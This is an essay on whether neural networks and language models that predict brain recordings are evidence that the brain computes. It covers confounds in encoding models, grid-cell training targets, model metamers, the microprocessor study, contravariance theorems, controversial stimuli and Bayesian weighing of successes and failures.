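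Finer recordings do not always show whether a model computes as the brain does. Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain* describes how the neuroscientist Tatiana Engel studies decisions with flexible models, whose equations are learned from neural data. Researchers usually judge such models by how well they predict new measurements. Mikhail Genkin and Engel tested this practice in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models* (2020), using artificial data from a process they had specified. Many models predicted the data equally well but did not match the process. Genkin and Engel had more success recovering the process when they compared models fitted to separate samples of data and trusted only the features the models shared.

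### Scores that rest on correlations in the data

Language models that have only processed text can predict activity in the auditory cortex while people listen to speech. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, traces this to the fact that words with more letters usually have more sounds. The auditory cortex tracks the sounds and the model's activity contains information about the letters, so a regression can predict the cortex's activity from the model's. When her group located and disrupted the model's information about word length, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

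The correlation does not explain everything that text models predict. In *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023) removed simple textual, visual and speech features from the activity of several models and compared what was left with fMRI from people reading and listening. Text models then fitted early sensory regions less well but still predicted much of the activity in later language regions. Speech models still predicted early auditory regions but lost all their predictive power in the later ones. The original scores alone would not have shown this difference. Toneva adds that her group noticed the problem because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. In a less familiar area, researchers might not know which correlation to look for.

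Another weakness of recordings made over time is that brain activity and many properties of a story change slowly, and two slowly changing series can appear related when they are not. Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, tested how much of language models' predictive success survives strict controls for this. The data came from electrodes inside the skulls of 10 people watching films and 8 people listening to a podcast, and from magnetic sensors around the heads of 11 people listening to stories. Jia took features from eight language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, and compared them with substitutes that should have been useless for prediction, such as random numbers that changed as slowly as the real features, and the models' own features shifted in time or computed from shuffled text.

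Jia tested 432 combinations of dataset, model, layer and linguistic quantity. In 67 of them, all from the electrode recordings, the real features beat both a simple baseline and the matched controls. Averaged over participants, the best available substitute outperformed the real features in all three datasets, by 0.044 to 0.067 in correlation.

These averages make the language models look worse than they should, because Jia compared each model with whichever substitute did best, and the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. The models were also small by current standards and barely predicted these recordings. Average correlations were below 0.01, and only 5,541 of 11,232 raw scores were positive, about as many as features unrelated to the brain would produce. The study therefore provides little evidence about models that predict the brain well. It does show how easily a positive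 score can arise, and why scores need to be compared with those of features that have the right time course but the wrong content.

### Grid cells that depend on the training target

Task-driven networks avoid some of these problems because nobody fits them to neurons before the comparison. One of the best-known examples concerns grid cells, each of which fires whenever an animal reaches any of several places in a room that form a regular triangular lattice. In 2018, two groups reported that networks trained to track their own position from their speed and direction had developed units with grid-like activity. This suggested that grid cells exist because tracking position requires them.

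Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained thousands of such networks, varying their architecture, settings and form of output. Almost all of the networks learned to track position, but very few developed grid-like units. Whether they did depended heavily on the training target. The networks that developed grids had to reproduce the activity of simulated "place cells", each of which fires in one part of a room, rather than report coordinates. Grids appeared when the designers gave each simulated cell a central region of excitation surrounded by a ring of inhibition, and the width of this profile helped set the spacing of the grid. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete object that real place cells are not known to have this profile.

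Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had worked on the earlier networks, replied that a mathematical theory predicts which targets lead to grids, so the choice of target was not arbitrary. Schaeffer's group answered that the theory describes the trained networks only loosely. Even if Sorscher is right, the theory attributes the grids to the target and certain constraints on the network, and tracking position is only part of that explanation. A researcher who had seen only the successful networks could easily have drawn a stronger conclusion about why brains have grid cells.

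### Images that a network treats as the same

A network can also match the brain on ordinary images and diverge from it on others. Jenelle Feather, Guillaume Leclerc, Aleksander Mądry and Josh McDermott looked for such cases in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). They recorded the activity that a natural image, such as a photograph of a dog, caused in one layer of a network. Then they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the new image caused almost the same activity in that layer. The result is a "model metamer" of the photograph. Every later layer depends on the matched one, so the network also gives both images the same label.

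If human vision discards the same information as the network, people should see a dog in both images too. They usually did when the metamer came from an early layer, but metamers from late layers often looked like meaningless texture or noise. The same happened with networks that recognise spoken words. Some changes to training, such as including images altered slightly to fool the network, made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but people still did worse than the network. Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people could not recognise, which suggests that some of the differences each network ignores are particular to that network and not required by the task. A network's score on the standard brain benchmarks was a poor guide to whether people could recognise its metamers.

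In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues collected many mismatches between neural networks and human vision. Their main criticism is that benchmarks such as Brain-Score use large sets of images in which shape, texture, colour and background vary together, so a network can score well by relying on a different property from the one people use. Psychologists avoid this by changing one property at a time. When Robert Geirhos and colleagues used images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it about 22% of the time. Gaurav Malhotra and colleagues added to each training image a single pixel whose position indicated the category. Networks came to depend on the pixel, while people given a comparable clue kept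 using shape.

Tal Golan, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and many co-signatories replied in a commentary that deep networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so a failure by ResNet-50 counts against that model and not the whole approach. Some of the failures have also shrunk. In 2023, a Google vision transformer with 22 billion parameters classified images by shape rather than texture about 87% of the time. That result answers the texture example but not the point about method, since a network could classify by shape without processing shape as people do.

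### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Nobody can check a conclusion about the brain's algorithm against a known answer, so Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscientists' methods to a system that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors, while it ran the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They could record every transistor without noise and repeat any experiment exactly.

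Jonas and Kording first disabled the transistors one at a time, as researchers study the effects of damage to parts of a brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each stopped one or two games. These transistors serve basic operations, such as adding, that the games use differently, though a neuroscientist might mistake some of them for "*Donkey Kong* transistors". Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although their role in producing the picture was very different from what this suggests. A statistical summary of the whole chip's activity did pick out its clock signal and the signals for reading and writing memory. None of the analyses recovered the chip's known organisation, in which instructions pass through a decoder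 to control registers and an adder.

The chip is a computer, so failing to find an algorithm with these methods is no evidence that a system doesn't compute. In the terms used earlier, the generic thesis was true of the chip, but the methods could not find the right specific hypothesis. The study's implications for brains are less clear. General-purpose chips use the same few circuits for every program, whereas parts of the brain are more specialised, and removing one neuron rarely stops anything. Jonas and Kording also mostly used exploratory analyses. Someone who already suspected that the chip contained an adder could have used the same recordings to test for one, which is closer to what researchers do when they compare a network with the visual cortex.

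### Whether hard tasks leave room for rivals

These cases show that different solutions are possible, but Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argue that they are rare for hard tasks. In *Explanatory Models in Neuroscience, Part 2* (2024), they propose the contravariance principle: the harder a task is, the fewer solutions a network of a given size can find, and the more alike those solutions are likely to be. Many programs can tell an all-black image from an all-white one, because checking any single pixel is enough, but far fewer can recognise a chair from any angle in a cluttered room. Exclusive-or is an easy task in this sense, so it is unsurprising that two solutions to it can be very different.

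The principle implies that evolution and engineers should have reached similar solutions if both had to solve the same hard task. This would explain why networks that recognised objects better also predicted monkey neurons better in 2014, and why early, middle and late layers often match the corresponding stages of the visual system. A defender of the principle could also say that tracking one's position in an empty box is too easy to force a network to develop grid cells.

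Cao and Yamins stated the idea informally. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved a version of it in *Contravariance Theory* for networks whose units take a weighted sum and then apply a simple nonlinear rule, such as rectification. They distinguish two ways for layers to match. Under "weak alignment", weighted sums of one layer's units, plus a constant, reproduce the other layer's activity, as in an encoding model. Under "strong alignment", each unit has its own counterpart in the other layer, differing at most in scale.

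For example, suppose that layer A has two units with activities a₁ and a₂, and that layer B's units have activities a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂. The layers are weakly aligned but not strongly aligned. Rectification then sets every negative number to 0:

| A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| 1, −1 | 0, 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| −1, 1 | 0, −2 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
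| −1, −1 | −2, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

After rectification, no weighted sum converts A into B. To match the last three rows, it would have to turn (1, 0) into (0, 2), (0, 1) into (0, 0), and (1, 1) into (2, 0). But any weighted sum that does the first two turns (1, 1) into (0, 2). The nonlinear step therefore reveals a difference between the units that was hidden under weak alignment.

Yamins and Nayebi's first theorem generalises this. If two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, the units that the task really uses in the earlier layer must match one to one. A rectifying unit counts as used only if its input is sometimes positive and sometimes negative and the next layer receives its output. The theorem also gives a minimum for the share of units that match:

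share of matched units ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the fewest units a network of that general design must use to solve the task. Yamins and Nayebi treat m as a measure of how hard the task is. If a layer has 100 units and the task requires at least 80, then at least 80% of the layer's units must have counterparts in the other network.

This theorem assumes that two layers are weakly aligned. A second result, called zippering, assumes this only for the final layer. If two networks are weakly aligned there and neither has redundant units, their earlier layers almost always match unit by unit as well, because a disagreement in an early layer would pass through the later nonlinear steps and show up at the end. "Almost always" here means that the exceptions occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights, as a line does in a room.

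Experiments on artificial networks are consistent with this. Yamins and Nayebi cite a comparison of networks that started from different random weights and learned to sort the same photographs. The networks were close to weakly aligned before each nonlinear step, became less aligned after it, and became more aligned again at the next layer. They also cite a study in which harder tasks made the activity of recurrent networks more similar while their weights became more different.

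Whether the theorems apply to a network and a brain depends on several assumptions, two of which Yamins and Nayebi say need testing. The first is that brains do not have many redundant units, which they speculate evolution would have removed to save energy. The second is that training does not favour the exceptional cases. It could in principle, because it does not pick weights at random, but they see no particular reason to expect this.

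Matching at the final layer requires more than agreeing on labels. Two systems can give every photograph the same label but differ in how strongly they favour it over the alternatives, in which case their final layers need not be weakly aligned. The theorem also applies only to inputs on which the final layers match. Feather's metamers show that people and networks that agree about photographs can disagree completely about other images.

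Real systems will at best match approximately, and the theorem's guarantee for approximate matches weakens quickly with depth. Each step back through the layers can multiply the error by some constant. If the constant were 2, an error at the end could correspond to one 32 times as large five layers earlier, and the formula squares that factor, giving 1,024. Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated the constants for real architectures, so nobody knows how much the theorem guarantees in practice.

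The theorems also start from two networks of the same general kind, so applying them to the cortex requires assuming that it works by something like weighted sums and simple nonlinear rules. They could help show which computation the brain performs, but someone who doubts that it performs any would reject that assumption.

### Stimuli that make models disagree

If several rival models remain, experimenters can look for conditions in which they make different predictions. Golan, Heiko Schütt and Kriegeskorte review this strategy in *Making models disagree to learn how brains compute* (2026) and call the resulting stimuli "controversial". In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), Kriegeskorte gives the example of handwritten digits. People and models both identify ordinary digits almost perfectly, so experimenters cannot use these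 to tell which model is right. Instead, a computer can adjust an image until one model labels it a 3 and another labels it a 7, and experimenters then ask people what they see.

The Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) notice links the method to Bayesian optimal experimental design, the practice of choosing the experiment expected to provide the most information. Suppose two models each start with a probability of 0.5 of being correct. For an ordinary 7, both predict that 99% of people will say "7", so that answer leaves the models equally plausible. For a controversial image, one model predicts a 0.9 probability that a person will say "3", and the other predicts 0.1. If the person says "3", the first model's probability of being correct rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the same thing happens with a second, independent image, it rises to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or almost 0.99.

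Golan, Prashant Raju and Kriegeskorte had tried this with people in *Controversial stimuli* (2020), using handwritten digits and small photographs. Most of the competing networks were discriminative: they learned only to assign labels to images. Others also learned what images in each category tend to look like, so they could recognise a digit by comparing how well a 3 or a 7 would account for it. These more generative models predicted people's judgements best in both tasks, but ordinary digits would have made it almost impossible to tell the two approaches apart.

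However, none of the models fully explained the judgements, and the method can rank only the models that researchers include. It also conflicts somewhat with the advice Yamins and Nayebi draw from contravariance, to use difficult tasks with natural stimuli from an animal's normal range. Controversial images are often strange, and people may deal with strange images in unusual ways. Still, if two models agree on all natural images, researchers can tell them apart only by using unnatural ones or by looking inside the brain while it handles the natural ones.

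### Prediction and explanation

Some neuroscientists think the problem goes beyond the choice of stimuli. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, argue that even perfect prediction would not explain how the brain works. They cite Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions well by adding epicycles (circles upon circles) to orbits around the Earth. Keyon Vafa and colleagues provide a modern example, which Zador (2026) describes in more detail in *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an essay for The Transmitter. Vafa's group simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits using Newton's laws and trained a transformer on them. The transformer predicted future positions very accurately, but when they trained it further to report the gravitational forces, the implied law of gravity was wrong and changed with the sample of data they examined.

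In this case, the right answer was simple and had produced all the training data. The brain's principles, if it has simple ones, are unlikely to be easier to recover. Serre and Pavlick find similar signs in Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Training on human choices made its internal activity fit human brain scans better. But critics found that it often departs from human behaviour in well-known experiments, and that it sometimes predicts choices accurately without any description of the task, by using regularities in the sequence of earlier choices. A person who had not been told the task could not do it that way. Serre and Pavlick give the mouse model described earlier more credit because it captured some facts about anatomy, but they say it does not reveal how the cortex's circuits compute.

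Zador thinks compression is what is missing. A good theory covers many observations with a short description that people can reason with, as Newton's law covers orbits, tides and falling apples. He thinks producing such descriptions remains a human activity for now. Yamins and Nayebi's work suggests this is already changing, because they credit ChatGPT-5.5-Pro with identifying the form of minimality they needed for one class of networks. A predictor trained on orbits may fail to find a law that another AI system could find by reasoning about the same data.

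Guest and van Rooij (2026) go further in *On Models, Prediction, and Scientific Roles Thereof* and deny that computationalists should judge models by numerical prediction at all. In their view, a computational model of cognition connects a theory with data, and treating it as a statistical summary of the data confuses two kinds of model. This view protects a theory from being rejected over a poor fit caused by incidental details. It also raises the question of what would count against the theory, since rival theories must still lead us to expect different observations in some cases.

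The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that models trained on enough brain data will keep improving. The article covers an exchange between Bing Brunton and Patrick Mineault, which the *Journal of Neuroscience* published on 11 November 2026. They debate whether models that predict brain activity will also help to explain it, and whether an explanation requires a model of the body.

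In an essay included in Zador and colleagues' report on NeuroAI, Brunton argues that nervous systems evolved together with bodies, and that the mechanics of a particular body can provide part of the control. On this view, a model that predicts neural activity from images may leave out much of what the neurons are for.

*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that matched an animal's behavior well with the wrong mechanism. The model connected a simulation based on the wiring of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body. The worm network received the fly's sensory signals, and an artificial network learned by trial and error to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, even though worms have no legs and flies have a different nervous system, because the learned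 connection made up for the mismatch. The fitted stage of an encoding model poses a milder form of the same risk, since it can also make up for differences between the model and the brain.

Some researchers who build large predictive models see a closer link between prediction and explanation. d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that the basis of a deep network's predictions can be opaque, but say that TRIBE v2 can still be used to break the cortex down into a hierarchy of functions and link these to particular representations. They compare the shift from many small experiments to one unified model to a similar shift in structural biology. Such a model can explain some facts about the brain by showing which areas respond to what, but it does not show how those areas produce their responses. Part of the dispute may therefore come from different uses of the word "explanation". *Do DNNs explain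 the visual system?* recommends that participants first define the term and specify which aspects of the system and the model they mean.

Explaining an algorithm requires knowing what would happen if someone changed one of its steps. *Trading places*, the Transmitter article cited earlier on Brain-Score, argues that this means measuring and manipulating a system's parts. Toneva wants researchers to treat AI models like laboratory animals, as complicated systems that nobody built to test a theory and that have to be investigated before anyone draws conclusions from them. Her word-length experiment is an example. She also proposes "brain-tuning", which means training a language model further on brain recordings from people listening to stories, and reports that tuned models better predict brain activity for new people and new stories. Tuning may make the models more useful to study, but it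 also fits them partly to brain data, which makes them weaker evidence that models and brains share principles.

Serre and Pavlick put their hopes in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside. Researchers have found, for example, that adding one pattern to a language model's activity makes it answer "good" with "bad", and adding another makes it answer with the Spanish "bueno". The same patterns work for other words. If human concepts are organised this way, the difference between the brain's responses to a word and its opposite should be similar across many pairs of words. Neuroscientists can test this with scans or electrodes.

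## How far a model's success should raise confidence in computationalism

If a network predicts the brain's responses well, that may be some evidence that the two work alike, and some evidence that the brain computes at all. It does not prove that they work alike, because a network can predict the responses well and still compute differently. The strength of the evidence depends on how surprising the match would be if the brain did not compute, and researchers often leave this consideration out of the argument.

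### From correlation to sameness

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, translated claims from published research into formal logic. Much of the reasoning, they argue, fits this pattern:

1. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, it does what humans do.
2. This model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity.
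3. So this model does what humans do.

The argument is valid, but its first premise is false, and Guest and Martin suspect that nobody would defend it if asked directly. Two clocks can have identical faces even if one runs on springs and gears and the other on a microchip. Someone who opened only the digital clock would learn nothing about the other's gears. Things that share no mechanism can also be correlated. Guest and Martin cite a cautionary 2021 paper that reports a correlation between the activity of mouse neurons and the price of a cryptocurrency.

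They think researchers can defend only the reverse premise, that if a model does what humans do, it will correlate with human data. Using that premise to infer from a correlation that the model does what humans do is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. It is like inferring that someone in France must be in Paris because everyone in Paris is in France.

Guest and Martin also object that researchers apply the false premise unevenly. Changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice can make a network mislabel an image it had labelled correctly. In a well-known example, a network labels an obvious panda a gibbon. If matching people on ordinary photographs showed that a network sees as people do, these adversarial images would not fool the network. They do fool it, so by the same logic the network must not match people on ordinary photographs either.

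Nobody draws that conclusion, because the match on ordinary photographs is well documented. The reasonable response is to give up the premise. According to Guest and Martin, researchers instead tend to say that the network needs different training or an extra mechanism, or that its mistake is somewhat human after all. They then rely on the premise again when the next model succeeds. Guest and Martin's follow-up, *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism* (2025), calls the result of not following arguments to their conclusions a "paradoxical praxis".

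Many neuroscientists would reply that they were not making a deductive argument. When they write that a match "suggests" a shared mechanism, they are claiming support for a hypothesis, not proof. Guest and Martin partly agree. They say in a footnote that they do not recommend deductive rules for inductive problems, and that they used logic because the arguments they found in the literature read as deductive. They also grant that a word like "may" can make the argument a legitimate probabilistic one, though readers may still draw the fallacious inference.

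But Guest and Martin don't think that calling the inference inductive is enough to rescue it. Inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as affirming the consequent, and it works only if there is a good explanation among the candidates. Inductions also need facts to support them. A chemist can generalise from the melting point of one sample of an element to all samples because elements are uniform, but not from one piece of wax to all waxes, because waxes are mixtures that differ. Guest and Martin want researchers to say which facts make networks and brains similar enough to generalise from one to the other.

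### How much a success is worth

An argument that affirms the consequent is never valid, but it can still provide strong evidence. A wet street is good evidence of rain in a town where little else wets the streets. It is no evidence of rain in a town where a truck washes every street each morning. Bayes' rule makes the difference exact. If C is computationalism and E is a model's success, then:

p(C given E) = p(E given C) × p(C) / [p(E given C) × p(C) + p(E given not-C) × p(not-C)]

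The probabilities in this section are invented for illustration. Suppose someone has 0.6 confidence in computationalism and 0.4 in its rivals combined. A model then achieves a success that had a probability of 0.5 if computationalism is true and 0.4 if a rival is true. The person's confidence in computationalism should rise to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.16), or about 0.65. If the success had a probability of only 0.1 under the rivals, confidence should rise to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.04), or about 0.88.

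| Probability of the success if computationalism is true | Probability if a rival is true | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The engineering achievement is the same in every row. Only the second column changes, and a model's score provides no information about that column.

Bayes' rule uses the conditional in the direction Guest and Martin endorse, from hypothesis to data. They warn that probabilistic inference, like deduction, needs true premises. Here the premises are the two probabilities, and computationalists and their critics are most likely to disagree about the second.

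The second probability rises with the number of attempts. As Guest and Martin point out, anyone can now build and train a deep network with standard software. Suppose each network has a 1 in 20 chance of fitting a set of recordings well for reasons unrelated to how the brain works. If researchers try 50 such networks independently, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.92. Some network would then very probably fit the recordings even if the brain did not compute. A good fit is stronger evidence if the researchers chose the model in advance.

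People can also overrate a long list of successes by treating each one as independent evidence. Ten independent successes, each with a probability of 0.5 if computationalism is true and 0.4 if it is false, would raise confidence from 0.6 to 0.93. But AI's successes are not independent. Rothschild (2026) argues in *The New Associationism* that language models, image generators and game-playing systems all depend on supervised learning, in which the system makes a guess and an error signal corrects it. Once this method had worked in one domain, success in the next was less surprising, whether or not cognition is computation. Success was still not guaranteed, and Rothschild considers it a real discovery that such different problems could be recast in a form that supplies usable corrections.

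### What the rivals predict

Some opponents of computationalism did make predictions that have failed. Colombo and Piccinini recount that René Descartes explained perception and memory mechanically but thought that reasoning produces genuinely new behaviour, which no fixed sequence of mechanical operations could. In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a programmable calculating machine, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Someone who concluded from such remarks that no machine could reason or create would have given today's AI a very low probability. Rothschild mentions systems that beat people at chess and Go, solve Mathematical Olympiad problems and write poetry. These systems are strong evidence against that view, as in the last row of the table.

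Most of computationalism's current rivals do not have to expect machines to fail. Dynamical theorists describe cognition as continuous change in a brain coupled to a body and its surroundings, and they can treat a network with feedback loops as one more dynamical system. Biological theorists tie cognition to properties of living tissue, and they can hold that a machine gets the same result by other means, as an aircraft flies without flapping its wings. AI's success is nearly as probable on these views as on computationalism, so it should do little to favor computationalism over them. The exception is the view that a specific capacity, such as holding a conversation, requires living tissue, because a machine that acquired the capacity would prove that view wrong.

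Rival theories are often too undeveloped for us to say how probable a model's success would be if they were true. Rothschild describes a similar gap in the study of learning. Scientists have no well-developed theory of the mechanisms by which people learn, but AI systems learn to do recognisably similar things, so he takes these systems as a natural provisional model of human learning. He leaves the question of how good the model is to developmental psychology, neuroscience and comparative cognition, and asks only what would follow if it were good. The lack of a better theory is a sensible reason to investigate a model but a weaker reason to believe it, because all the available explanations may be poor.

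Some of the clearest predictions of failure came from critics of neural networks, who were not necessarily critics of computation. In 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were "principled reasons for thinking that such models cannot explain" structured thinking and learning from a single example. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who defended classical computationalism, had complained in 1988 that connectionists treat learning as a kind of statistical modelling. When networks later did much more than these critics expected, part of the effect was to move confidence from one version of computationalism to another. The classical row below represents someone who expected networks to fail:

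| Hypothesis | Confidence before | Probability of the networks' success | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural computationalism | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Classical computationalism | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Non-computational rivals | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Confidence in the neural version of computationalism rises a great deal, but confidence in computationalism as a whole stays at 0.60. So the success of neural networks can be strong evidence about how the brain computes, if it does, without adding more than a negligible amount of evidence about whether the brain computes at all.

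### Whether likeness to the cortex adds anything

These examples use only a network's performance as evidence. A network's resemblance to the cortex is further evidence only if its performance had not already made that resemblance certain. Yamins and Nayebi conclude from their theorems that, for minimal networks on hard enough tasks, good performance eventually guarantees even a unit-by-unit match. If they are right, such a network's resemblance to the cortex adds no evidence once its performance is known.

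But someone who doubts that the brain computes has no reason to apply the theorems to it, and so can't use them to predict the likeness. The likeness may therefore be informative for someone undecided but redundant for a convinced neural computationalist. Suppose someone's confidence in computationalism is 0.65 after they learn how well a network performs. If the likeness has a probability of 0.9 under computationalism and 0.6 under its rivals, learning of it raises their confidence to about 0.74.

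The value of 0.6 for the rivals may even be too low, because the brain and the network receive the same images, and anyone can expect their responses to reflect some of the same regularities. Yamins and Nayebi note that even untrained networks often predict neurons well above chance. They are more impressed that the layers match the visual areas in the right order. If a network fitted the recordings merely because it offered a very large choice of features, we would not expect its layers to show that order.

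Different measures of a model's similarity to the brain also overlap. Yamins and Nayebi cite a comparison of many models in which regression scores correlated at 0.73 with scores from representational similarity analysis. A model that does well on one measure will probably do well on the other, so the second result adds less evidence than the first.

In practice, better performance has stopped making models more like the brain. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compares how well networks with different accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, predict the activity of neurons in the monkey inferior temporal cortex. On the Brain-Score benchmark, more accurate networks predicted this activity better up to about 70% accuracy, where they explained roughly half of the neural variance. Beyond that point,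 more accurate networks predicted it less well.

Linsley and colleagues found the same reversal with other recordings and a library of several hundred networks. 111 of these recognised objects about as accurately as people, and four were more accurate. EVA-02, a 2023 network that recognises objects more accurately than people, matched the neurons only as well as a small network from 2019.

They also asked people to highlight the parts of each photograph that helped them recognise the object, and compared these with the parts that most influenced each network. The best-matching network explained about half of the variance in what people highlighted, and more accurate networks explained much less. Many of these more accurate networks relied on backgrounds, watermarks and other details that people consider less important.

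This decline is compatible with Yamins and Nayebi's theorems, because naming the contents of web photographs may not be the task that shaped the visual cortex, and very large networks may be far from minimal. In a layer ten times as wide as the task requires, the theorems guarantee a match for only a tenth of the units.

The decline limits how advocates can combine their evidence. The most accurate networks show most clearly that computation is enough for recognising objects, while less accurate ones are better evidence about how the brain does it. Nobody has built a network that combines the performance of the former with the brain-likeness of the latter, so advocates cannot credit a single system with both.

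### What failures do

If a success would raise confidence, a failure has to lower it. In the first worked example, success had a probability of 0.5 under computationalism and 0.4 under its rivals, so failure had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. Someone whose confidence would have risen from 0.60 to 0.65 after a success must therefore lower it to 0.56 after a failure. In the second example, where success would have raised confidence to 0.88, failure lowers it to 0.45. This is a probabilistic version of Guest and Martin's complaint about uneven treatment. Researchers who treat failures as minor have to treat the corresponding successes as minor too, unless the successes were much less likely than the failures.

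A failure usually counts most directly against a specific hypothesis, but it can also lower confidence in computationalism as a whole. Suppose computationalism comes in three versions, each with a confidence of 0.2, and its rivals have a combined confidence of 0.4. An experiment refutes one version, and its result was equally probable under all the other hypotheses. The two surviving versions now total 0.4, as do the rivals. After rescaling so that the total is 1, confidence in computationalism has fallen from 0.6 to 0.5, even though confidence in each surviving version has risen from 0.2 to 0.25.

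If a second version fails in the same way, the probability of computationalism falls to 0.33. Refuting the third would reduce it to 0 only if there were no other versions, and the brain might perform some computation that nobody has thought of yet. If the three versions start at 0.15 each and unknown versions together start at another 0.15, refuting all three leaves computationalism at about 0.27, because the failed models don't rule out the unknown versions.

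A result that refutes one version of computationalism may also support another. Suppose again that three versions each have a probability of 0.2. Suppose also that a result is impossible under the first, and that its probability is 0.8 under the second and 0.4 under the third and the rivals. If the result occurs, the probability of the generic thesis stays at 0.6. The dispute over dopamine could end this way, since a result that refutes one algorithm may be what the other predicts.

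A network's errors on adversarial images are strong evidence against the hypothesis that people recognise objects the way that network does. They give researchers little reason to doubt the broader thesis that the brain computes if few people based their confidence in it on that network. But researchers cannot reasonably ignore these errors when they cite the network's score on ordinary photographs.

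### Whether the generic thesis can be tested

As Doerig and colleagues explain, Pierre Duhem and later Willard Van Orman Quine argued that a theory yields predictions only with the help of auxiliary assumptions. A failed prediction therefore shows that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. So scientists need not reject a theory whenever one of its predictions fails, as a simple reading of the philosopher Karl Popper would require. When planets strayed from their predicted orbits, for example, astronomers kept Newton's laws and looked for an unseen planet.

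The generic thesis needs more additional assumptions than most theories to make predictions. By itself, it does not imply that any cell will fire at any moment or that any network will reach a given score. Colombo and Piccinini acknowledge that it is not a strong guide to research, whereas specific hypotheses are. A specific hypothesis can fail even when it fits an animal's choices. For example, an animal that needs a minute to work out whether to flee from a predator will not survive, so a proposed computation that would take that long in neural tissue must be wrong.

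Evidence that neural signals depend on the specific chemistry of their medium would count against the generic thesis, because the process would then lack medium flexibility. Experiments on that question test the thesis more directly than any benchmark score does. Evidence that people can do something no digital computer can would not refute the thesis, which also covers non-digital computation. For example, Turing proved in 1936 that no Turing machine can determine, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is a theorem. Even if a person could do so without fail, nobody could confirm it from a finite number of correct answers, because a machine can store any finite list of answers.

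The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to judge ideas that are this hard to test. He described science as the work of research programmes, each with a hard core of assumptions that its members do not question and a surrounding belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they test and replace. A programme is progressive if its members keep producing new ideas and predictions, some of which turn out to be correct. It is degenerating if they mostly keep confirming similar ideas.

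Doerig and colleagues apply this to the use of neural networks as brain models, which they call neuroconnectionism. The core of the programme is that researchers can best understand the brain's computations, representations and learning by modelling them in artificial networks. The belt consists of claims about particular networks, such as that a convolutional network is a good model of human vision. Doerig and colleagues treat failures in the belt as "signposts, not roadblocks". On this view, errors on adversarial images show that current networks lack some mechanism that makes human vision robust, and researchers should look for it.

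They support this with the history of vision models. HMAX, an early model similar to the neocognitron, reproduced the tuning of cells in the inferior temporal cortex but could not recognise objects in natural photographs. Convolutional networks could recognise them, but critics objected that these networks had no feedback and needed enormous numbers of labelled images. Researchers then built networks with recurrent connections, which better matched the later part of the neural response, and networks that learned without labels, which matched brain activity about as well as the earlier ones.

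Each of these steps repaired a known fault, but such repairs also occur in degenerating research programmes. Findings that nobody was trying to reproduce are better evidence of progress. In 2020 Pinglei Bao and colleagues mapped objects by reducing the activity in the late layers of an object-recognition network to a few dimensions. Cells across the monkey inferior temporal cortex responded along the axes of this map, including cells in areas whose preferences had puzzled neuroscientists.

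In a smaller example, Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the parts of photographs that people had highlighted. The networks then predicted the activity of monkey neurons better, although the highlighting contained no neural data. This suggests that researchers can reverse the decline in networks' likeness to the brain, though not by pursuing accuracy alone.

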